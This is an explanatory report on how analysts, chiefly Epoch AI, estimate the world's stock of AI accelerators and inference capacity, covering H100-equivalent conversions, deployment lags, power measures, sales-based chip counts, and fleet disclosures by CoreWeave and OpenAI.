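# Estimating the size and distribution of installed AI inference capacity

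## What inference capacity is and how it is measured

AI inference capacity is the amount of computing hardware available for running trained AI models, as opposed to training them. If governments agreed to limit or monitor the running of AI models, they would need to know how much of this hardware exists and who holds it. No public register records this. Chip vendors report revenue more readily than unit counts, and AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so analysts infer the total from company accounts, press reports, electricity figures and images of buildings. Much of the best open work comes from one research organisation, Epoch AI, which publishes regularly updated estimates of who has bought AI chips and who uses them. An estimate is useful only if the reader knows what it counts, because the number of chips sold, the number running and the number serving customers can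 differ widely.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights slightly each time it predicts wrongly. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the model computes answers to requests. It processes requests and produces answers in tokens, chunks of text that average somewhat less than an English word. Inference is not limited to chatbots. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta also use AI chips heavily to select advertisements and rank content, which is inference too.

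Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and companies do both on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

Most accelerators can do both training and inference. The same Nvidia GPUs can train a model one month and serve customers the next, though Amazon designed its older Inferentia line only for inference. The split within a company also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and half for research and training in 2025, whereas research and training took the larger share the year before.

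"Inference capacity" can mean all the hardware that could serve models, or only the hardware now serving them. Estimating how many tokens the world produces today requires the smaller figure. A treaty that capped inference would need to cover all the hardware that could serve models, since an operator can switch training chips to serving without buying anything.

### The H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips is not much use when one model of chip does several times the work of another. Analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on a chip's specification sheet, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a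 coarse format that developers now use widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. The H100's rating is 1,979 trillion such operations per second, which gives:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second, or 0.66 of an H100, so one million of them equal about 660,000 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the same ratio as about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e.

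Some sources define H100e differently, so a figure in H100e needs a stated definition. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of how AI might develop, converts chips using total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 times 8). For most chips, this method gives the same result as comparing 8-bit operations, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Nvidia's GB300 is an exception. It equals 2.5 H100s by 8-bit operations, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), but its 4-bit rate of about 15,000 trillion operations per second gives it a score of 60,000, or 3.8 H100e.

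H100e is a better measure of training capacity than of inference capacity. Training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but a model writing out its answer runs only as fast as memory can deliver the weights, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out in detail. This can make a large difference. An Epoch AI index, as summarised by Nexithon Technologies, rates one GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps), ten times the ratio based on 8-bit operations.

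### From sale to use

A chip passes through several stages before it answers anyone's question, and published totals stop at different ones.

Nvidia and other vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. The assembler builds and ships the servers, and the cloud company then has to install them, connect them and secure power for them. The installed base is all accelerators sold and not yet retired, including any that are not switched on. Operational capacity is the part of the installed base that is running in a data center. Some operational chips may be idle between requests, held in reserve or down for repair, so fewer are in use at any given moment.

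The deployment lag, the time between when a chip's sale is booked and when the chip is running, is not well known. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the whole lag is between half a quarter and two quarters.

When the stock of AI chips is growing quickly, a delay of a few months between sale and operation substantially reduces the share of chips that are running. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. A stock that triples every year grows by a factor of 1.32 each quarter, so a one-quarter lag leaves about 24% of everything sold not yet running, and a two-quarter lag leaves 42%. The article gives similar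 figures, with roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million operational under the shorter lag or 12 million under the longer. If the stock only doubled each year, a one-quarter lag would leave about 16% not yet running.

Counting retired chips also overstates installed capacity, though by a smaller amount. Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out or scrapped chips from its cumulative sales, reasoning that recent purchases make up most of the computing power. This is reasonable while sales are growing, but it would cause a significant error after some years of flat sales.

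### Three measures of power

Companies often describe their fleets in gigawatts instead of chips, and the figure can refer to chip power, IT power, or facility power. Chip power is the rated draw of the accelerators alone. IT power covers all the computing equipment, including servers and the network. Facility power is the draw of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE).

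Epoch AI's parameters for one GPU in a rack of Nvidia GB200s show how much the measures differ. The facility range below is the IT figure multiplied by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7.

| Measure | What it adds | Watts per GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | The accelerator's own rating | 1,200 |
| IT power | Server, networking and other computing equipment | 2,090 |
| Facility power | Cooling and electrical losses | 2,300 to 3,550 |

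Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which matches the efficient end of that range. The rule matters when comparing a total based on chips with one based on grid connections. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of over 10 GW for the chips it tracked, but that was chip power, and the sites to run them would need about 20 GW. All three are also ratings, close to the most the equipment can draw for a sustained period, so the electricity a site uses over a year is normally less than its rating implies.

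OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity for the end of 2025 without specifying whether it meant IT power or facility power, which affects estimates of its computing capacity. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power, and its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate falls to just over 1 million. Epoch AI found that surprisingly low, and a separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending came to 1.64 million, which is decent evidence that OpenAI meant IT power.

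### Owners, hosts and users

A chip's owner is the party that holds it, its host runs the building where it sits, and its user is the party whose models run on it. Different parties often fill these roles, but Google fills all three when it runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs in its own data center.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that uses chips it doesn't own. It rents nearly all the hardware behind ChatGPT, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those chips appear under the three suppliers in a table of owners and under OpenAI in a table of users, so adding the two tables together counts them twice.

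Several kinds of companies rent out AI chips or the facilities that house them. Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, which also include Amazon, Google and Meta (some analysts leave Oracle out). CoreWeave is a neocloud, one of the younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Colocation hosts lease buildings, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. A colocation host can know exactly how much electricity a tenant draws without knowing what the tenant computes.

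Companies can also lease out capacity that they themselves lease. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, while Meta, which has no cloud business, has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI. The data center, in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100e, and its user changed without any chips being moved.

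"Owner" is hard to define precisely, and "user" is harder. Epoch AI informally treats the company that controls the chips as their owner, even where outside investors or the building's developer hold a stake through a joint venture. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and by the definition above OpenAI is the user of those chips, because they run its models. But OpenAI cannot reassign them to research, and Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 GW probably leaves them out. Including them could add up to roughly 25%. Amazon and Google also offer Anthropic's models to their customers, but Epoch AI does not try to exclude those chips from Anthropic's figure, because Anthropic pays for them. Two rows of the same table can therefore use slightly different definitions.

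The location of AI computing capacity doesn't show who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that about three quarters of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers is in the United States, but customers can use many of those systems remotely through the cloud. An international regime would have to decide whether to deal with the owners, hosts or users of these systems. Owners have the purchase records, hosts can provide physical access and measure electricity use, and only users can be relied on to know which models are running.

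### Four factors

These distinctions fit into one identity:

inference capacity = chips × performance per chip × share operational × share used for inference

"Chips" here means the installed base, and performance is in H100e. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a country's companies have bought one million accelerators averaging 2 H100e each, that 80% of them are running, and that half of the running capacity serves models. Then

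1,000,000 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 800,000 H100e

Without the last factor, the result is 1.6 million H100e, the amount the country could devote to inference if it stopped all training and research.

Multiplying averages can overstate operational capacity, because newer chips are more powerful and also the most likely to be still in crates. Suppose the invented million consists of 500,000 old chips at 1 H100e each, all running, and 500,000 new ones at 3 H100e each, of which 60% are running. The average is still 2 H100e per chip, and 80% of the chips are still running. But operational capacity is 500,000 plus 900,000, or 1.4 million H100e, and the half that serves models is 700,000 H100e, not the 800,000 that the averages give. Measuring the operational share by computing power (here 70%) instead of by number of chips avoids this error, as does calculating capacity separately for each type of chip.

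The errors in the four factors also multiply. If each factor were off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of about 2.1. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty would be closer to a factor of 1.4. But errors are less likely to be independent when several of the inputs come from the same organisation's models.

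An analyst can estimate the number of operational chips from power instead of sales, by dividing a fleet's IT power by the IT watts per chip. This avoids having to guess how many sold chips are still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI used this method to convert OpenAI's 1.9 GW into 1.74 million H100e, although it still had to assume a deployment lag to work out which generations of chip the fleet contained.

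## Counting chips from vendors' sales

Dividing a fleet's power by the watts per chip works for OpenAI because OpenAI disclosed its power. No equivalent figure exists for the world, so estimates of the global stock start from chip vendors' revenue. Nvidia is the most important vendor, with chips that account for over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales data. As a listed company, it has to report its revenue every quarter.

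### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into networking (cables, switches and the like) and compute, which covers GPUs and servers along with a small amount of software and cloud services. Epoch AI turns the compute figure into chips in four steps:

1. Subtract software and cloud services, at 1% to 5% of the total.
2. Split the rest among types of chip, quarter by quarter, mainly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the accounts.
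3. Divide the revenue for each type by its average price, using a range of prices from press reports and analysts.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, then take the median and the spread of the results.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2025 ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Compute revenue that year was $102.3 billion. About 80% of hardware revenue came from the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, at an average of about $28,200 each. With 3% taken off for software and cloud:

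$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

The full model gives 2.67 million for calendar 2024. Most of the difference comes from rounding the Hopper share up to 80%. Nvidia earned about $11 billion that year from its newer Blackwell chips and, by analysts' estimates, about $12 billion from the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip designed for China. Subtracting those amounts directly, instead of using the 80% share, lowers the estimate to 2.7 million.

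Price is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, which gives 3.2 million chips at the low price and 2.5 million at the high one. Prices in press reports vary even more, from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare GPU and others are for a GPU's share of a complete server. One estimate puts the server share about 38% higher. Nvidia sells both, so its average revenue per chip is somewhat above the price of a bare GPU, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. The split between chip generations is more certain. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the quarter ending April 2025.

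The simulated spread is fairly narrow. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's median is 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. This interval reflects only the errors that the modellers thought to include, so a comparison with outside figures is a better test of the estimate's accuracy.

### Nvidia's own totals

Nvidia provided one such check in late 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it had sold through October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells, but Nvidia was counting each of the two dies (pieces of silicon) in a package as a GPU. The usual count, one GPU per package, is 3 million. The last row of the table converts the Hopper and Blackwell counts to H100e, at 2.53 per Blackwell.

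| Sales outside China through October 2025 | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Model compared with Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% higher |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% lower |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | 7% lower |

The model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, but this could explain only about half of the Blackwell shortfall. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8.5 billion, enough to buy roughly 220,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells.

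Price could explain the rest of the gap. The model uses an average price of about $39,000 per GPU, based on the GB200 and GB300, the versions that Nvidia mostly sells in racks of 72 GPUs. Standalone B200s are slightly cheaper, and the less powerful B100 is cheaper still. An average of about $33,000 would close the whole gap without moving any revenue between generations. That average is plausible, since HSBC analysts put the GB200 at $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU when sold outside a rack. If many of the missing chips were B100s, the shortfall in computing power would be smaller than the shortfall in chips.

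Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model has about $126 billion of Hopper revenue, and Epoch AI does not fully explain the difference. Some of it may come from rounding or from server parts that Nvidia sells alongside its chips.

The close match on Hopper is limited evidence of the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI partly fitted the count to Huang's number. In January 2026 it found a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to its original level. Epoch AI reports no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% gap there is a better guide to how wrong the method can be.

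### Google, AMD, Amazon and the Chinese vendors

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it makes. It buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, so Broadcom's revenue includes Google's spending on TPUs. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year was $12.2 billion, and its executives said that 65% to 70% came from custom accelerators, which Epoch AI converts to $8 to $8.5 billion. The other main customer was Meta, which reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom. That leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

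Google's price per chip is also secret, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make (silicon, memory, packaging and assembly) and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 per chip if the seller's margin were 50%, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000, at which the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch's median.

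Estimates of total TPU computing power depend more on the mix of versions than on the number of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google moves production to each new TPU version. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%.

Estimating chip counts from sales is getting harder as Broadcom gains customers. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled from a year earlier to $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts that quarter's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100 equivalents. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* notes that Broadcom has started shipping a chip for OpenAI, so analysts now have to separate OpenAI's share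 of the revenue from Google's.

AMD's accounts combine sales of AI GPUs and server processors, so Epoch AI estimates the number of GPUs from AMD's statement that they brought in over $5 billion in revenue in 2024, and from reported prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip that year. The 2025 estimates are less certain because AMD gave no comparable total.

Estimates of chip stocks can be badly wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, mostly by scaling up from two large data center sites built for Anthropic. It noted in its data that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was 1.8 times too high, an error of about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, though "landed" could mean either delivered or running.

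For Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips in total, although it may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, or 530,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers equal about 390,000 H100e, which is below that interval, so the interval is narrower than the range of its sources' estimates.

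Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are much easier to count because its annual report gives unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI uses revenue from cheap chips for small devices to estimate that they made up about 7,200 of these sales. It counts the remaining 110,000 or so as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's data center chip. At 0.26 H100e each, these add less than 30,000 H100e to the world total.

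### A check from chip packaging

Nearly all high-end accelerators go through a manufacturing step called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), so they can be counted without using Nvidia's revenue. In this step, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the processor and its memory together on a thin piece of silicon called an interposer. It cuts a known number of interposers from each wafer. TSMC could not meet demand for CoWoS in 2023 and 2024, so its output in those years was close to its capacity.

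In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 commentary in the journal *Joule*, De Vries-Gao used analysts' estimates of that packaging capacity. The analysts put it at 327,400 wafers in 2024, with 48%, or about 158,000 wafers, going to Nvidia. About 43,000 of these were for Blackwell, which uses a newer variant of the process. The remaining 115,000 or so, each yielding 29 interposers, were enough for 3.34 million Hopper chips.

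For a fair comparison, Epoch AI's sales figures need two adjustments. They have to include Nvidia's chips for China, which use the same packaging capacity, and they have to be shifted earlier, because chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold. The last column uses Epoch AI's own rule for this shift, which assigns two thirds of each quarter's chips to the previous quarter. Ampere is the generation before Hopper, and its main chip was the A100.

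| Chips | Packaged in the year (de Vries-Gao) | Sold in the year (Epoch AI) | Sales moved back eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 0.77 million | 0.29 million | 0.23 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 0.80 million | 1.01 million | 1.42 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 3.34 million | 3.63 million | 3.64 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 0.30 million | 0.20 million | 0.55 million |
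| AMD MI300 series, 2024 | 0.39 million | 0.43 million | 0.49 million |

Over the two years, the packaging method gives 5.2 million Nvidia chips and the adjusted sales give 5.8 million. The 11% difference is small for two methods with so little in common. The methods agree much less well on the 2023 split between generations, but de Vries-Gao simply assumed that Ampere and Hopper each used half of Nvidia's wafers. Nvidia said the A100 was at the tail end of its sales by September 2023, which favors the sales model's split. For Blackwell, de Vries-Gao cautiously assumed seven chips per wafer. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated 14, which would give 0.60 million Blackwell chips, close to the adjusted sales figure.

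The result depends on which wafer estimates are used. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces estimates that give Nvidia 200,000 wafers in 2024 instead of 158,000. That would be enough for about 4.6 million Hopper chips, 25% more than the sales model's figure. So the packaging evidence supports the sales totals to within about a quarter, and probably can't be more precise while TSMC keeps its capacity figures private.

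Counts based on vendors' sales are still precise enough to correct some much higher claims. An appendix by de Vries on the Greenpeace website cites a study that counted 3.76 million Nvidia data center GPUs in 2023, about three times as many as Epoch AI did. Analysts think TSMC could process 126,500 wafers that year with CoWoS, the packaging that Hopper chips need. Nvidia used less than half of those wafers, and even all of them would have been enough for only about 3.7 million Hopper chips. The study probably included lower-grade cards that don't need CoWoS.

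For 2025, Epoch AI converted its chip counts into wafers and found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS capacity, which it estimated at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. This is a consistency check rather than a second count, because the chip numbers come from the sales model. It still limits how much the model could be undercounting, since output more than about 10% higher would have exceeded TSMC's capacity. The limit may be looser in practice because of capacity at Amkor and ASE, which DIGITIMES forecast would together reach 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC.

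### The world total and its growth

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates Epoch AI's first world total, just over 15 million H100e, to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI's figure in May was about 20 million. Little of that increase reflects chips sold in 2026, because the January total used Nvidia accounts ending in late October 2025 and Broadcom accounts ending in early November, while the May total runs to the end of 2025.

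Epoch AI has published two growth rates for computing capacity, both fitted to quarterly chip sales. The first is about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI describes it as growth in total capacity, but it measures growth in the capacity added each quarter. The second, reported in October 2026, is about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The first rate is higher because it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100. The more recent rate is better for projecting forward.

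The stock, which tripled in 2025, has its own growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. Working backward from 20 million H100e gives the earlier years:

| Year | Added during the year | Stock at year end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 1.7 million | |
| 2024 | 4.9 million | 6.7 million | 3.9 times |
| 2025 | 13.3 million | 20 million | 3 times |

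The stock grew faster than additions in 2025 because it was small at the start of the year compared with what vendors sold that year. As the stock gets larger, its growth rate falls toward that of additions. The latest figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

The 20 million figure is now almost a year old. If vendors add 2.5 times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, they will sell about 33 million H100e, and the total will pass 50 million by the end of December. This projection could be high. The wafer estimates that Alderson reproduces are only about 1.5 times as large for 2026 as for 2025, so for the projection to hold, each wafer would have to yield about 1.7 times as much computing power. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. These signs may reflect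 a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, through July 2026.

### From chips sold to chips running

A count based on sales leaves out finished chips that vendors have not yet sold. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of the inventory to GPUs and estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. On those figures, the finished goods would be equivalent to roughly a million B200s. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Those H200s alone equal 3.5% of the world total.

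Chip retirement matters less for now. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years, so some from 2022 may already be out of use. But the 2022 chips in its data total only about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the total at the end of 2025. If every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 had failed, the total would fall by about 8%. An older Epoch AI estimate, covering only Nvidia, found that older generations tend to make up less than half of cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. If a treaty halted production, however, chip lifespan would become one of the most important numbers in the estimate.

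The assumed deployment lag changes the estimate by much more than the model's 7% gap with Nvidia's disclosure. Assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one lowers the capacity running at the end of 2025 from about 16 million H100e to about 12 million. The same uncertainty affects estimates for individual companies. Epoch AI puts the operational share of Meta's fleet at the end of 2024 between 47% and 84%.

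The lag probably varies from year to year. Many GB200 racks overheated in early 2025, and cloud companies that had already received them reportedly waited months to put them into service, so an unusually small share of the chips sold would have been running then. Such a backlog can't grow forever, though, because customers eventually stop paying for chips they can't install. Epoch AI reasons that if Nvidia's sales stay strong, there was probably no severe bottleneck in the recent past.

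Using a single lag for every chip also biases the result, usually downward. Suppose that a third of chips start running at once and the rest wait a year, in a market where the stock triples annually. All of the first group is running, along with a third of the second:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 56% of the stock

Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give 33%. Even the correct average lag, eight months, would give only 48%. Many of the newest chips go into service quickly, and in a fast-growing market the newest chips make up a large part of the total. So if a minority of chips take very long to install, 12 million could be too low even with an average lag of two quarters.

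### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI tracks data center accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It excludes gaming GPUs, which some people use to run AI models, as well as Nvidia's chips for workstations and cars. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centers, so these other lines are much smaller in dollar terms.

Omitting lower-grade data center cards is more of a problem. Epoch AI's model sets sales of Nvidia's L40 to zero but leaves the revenue from those cards in the compute figure and converts it into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to $3 billion in 2023. At that year's H100 price, this would mean that between 65,000 and 98,000 of the roughly 890,000 H100s counted never existed.

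Several large buyers also design chips for their own use. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some Maia chips but has said little about how many. Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, was missing from Epoch AI's totals as of February 2026 because Amazon had not disclosed volumes.

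Among smaller vendors, Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. It probably sold far fewer, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year. Groq, a startup that makes chips for fast inference, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. Cerebras has a major contract with OpenAI but has published little about its shipments, and Epoch AI found no concrete sales figures for a third startup, SambaNova.

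Epoch AI estimates that all the accelerators it doesn't track make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It says that its research on most of the companies that make them was shallow, and that the estimate is based partly on the assumption that it would have heard of any vendor as large as AMD. The packaging data offer some support, since the four biggest designers used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, but those data don't cover chips made without CoWoS.

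## What cloud companies and AI developers disclose

Sales figures give a world total but don't show where chips went or whether they are running. Some companies that own or rent chips disclose the size of their fleets, usually in megawatts. Converting megawatts into H100e requires assumptions about how much power each chip needs and which chips the fleet contains. The neocloud CoreWeave has published enough data to test the first assumption and partly test the second.

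### CoreWeave

In March 2025 CoreWeave filed an S-1, the registration document that a US company submits before selling shares to the public. The filing gave GPU counts and power for three year-ends. CoreWeave's quarterly reports for 2025 gave power but not GPU counts.

| End of year | GPUs | Active power | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 |
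| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW | |

The 2022 figure is too low for a fleet of H100s, and Epoch AI concludes that CoreWeave then had a mixture of older and weaker cards. The additions made in 2024 are the best guide to what an H100 needs, because nearly all of them were H100s or H200s, which have the same rated power. If CoreWeave retired nothing that year:

(360 − 70) MW ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) GPUs = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per GPU

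The chip is rated at 700 W, so the rest of the computing equipment uses slightly more power than the chip. Epoch AI also calculated the figure from Nvidia's server specifications and got 1,454 W, which is 1% lower. The close match suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power, since including even very efficient cooling would have raised the result to about 1,600 W.

CoreWeave added 490 MW in 2025, more than half of it in the last quarter. Many of the new chips were Blackwells, so instead of 1,472 W per chip, Epoch AI assumes 2,080 W for a B200 and 2,258 W for a B300. It also assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the deployment lag shrank from one quarter early in the year to about five weeks by the end. On these assumptions, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, or about 532,000 H100e. Older chips add 249,000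 H100e, for a deployed fleet of 781,000 H100e (90% interval 758,000 to 805,000).

That interval is narrow because the model's chip mix is largely assumed. One megawatt can power 679 H100s or 481 B200s, and those B200s are equivalent to about 1,216 H100s. The fleet would be 582,000 H100e if all 490 MW had gone to Hoppers and 845,000 if it had all gone to B200s.

CoreWeave probably also held chips that were waiting for power. Including them raises Epoch AI's estimate to 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI's write-up describes the addition as 79,000 GPUs, but the total GPU count rises by only 23,000, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.

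Epoch AI checks the fleet estimate against CoreWeave's revenue by assuming that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the hours. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This match supports the year-end figure less strongly than it appears to, because about $3.5 billion of the implied revenue comes from the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed. The capacity added in the fourth quarter ran for only half of that quarter on average, so it contributes only about $0.3 billion, and a large error in it would barely change the total. The result also depends on the 80% assumption. At 90%, the implied revenue would be $5.5 billion.

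Epoch AI's other check uses Abilene, a large Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, where it estimates 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power. The same ratio would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e, which is close to the estimate being checked. But Abilene uses Blackwell chips, so 510,000 H100e is about 200,000 GPUs, or 2,900 W per GPU. That is 40% more than the figure used in the model for a B200. Oracle may have had power ready before all the chips arrived. But if Blackwells need that much power, CoreWeave's fleet was closer to 660,000 H100e.

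The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion* reports that CoreWeave had 1.5 GW of active power by the end of June 2026, after adding nearly 500 MW in three months. If everything added since December was Blackwell, the fleet had reached about 1.5 to 1.6 million H100e, roughly double its size six months earlier. At the same rental prices and 80% utilization, that fleet would earn about $3.6 billion in a quarter. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion. This is a better test than the one for 2025 because Blackwells account for about 70% of the implied revenue. However, rental prices rose in 2026, so a smaller fleet could have earned the same amount.

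### OpenAI

OpenAI has never published how many chips it uses, but it has disclosed its power capacity at three year-ends. Epoch AI converts these figures as follows.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | 917 |

Power roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

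The conversion assumes OpenAI's suppliers gave it the same mix of Nvidia chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and that OpenAI kept them, since it rents mostly on long contracts. The model divides each year's added power between chip types according to each type's share of the total power the mix draws. Epoch AI gives a simplified example in which Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s at 1,500 W and A100s at 1,000 W. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, 60 MW would go to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, enough for 40,000 of each.

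Epoch AI's result ranges from 0.83 to 1.16 times its central estimate depending on the assumed deployment lag, which affects how many of the chips added in 2025 were Blackwells. OpenAI may also have received new chips earlier than most customers, in which case the estimate is somewhat low. Abilene alone had about 100,000 Blackwells by September 2025.

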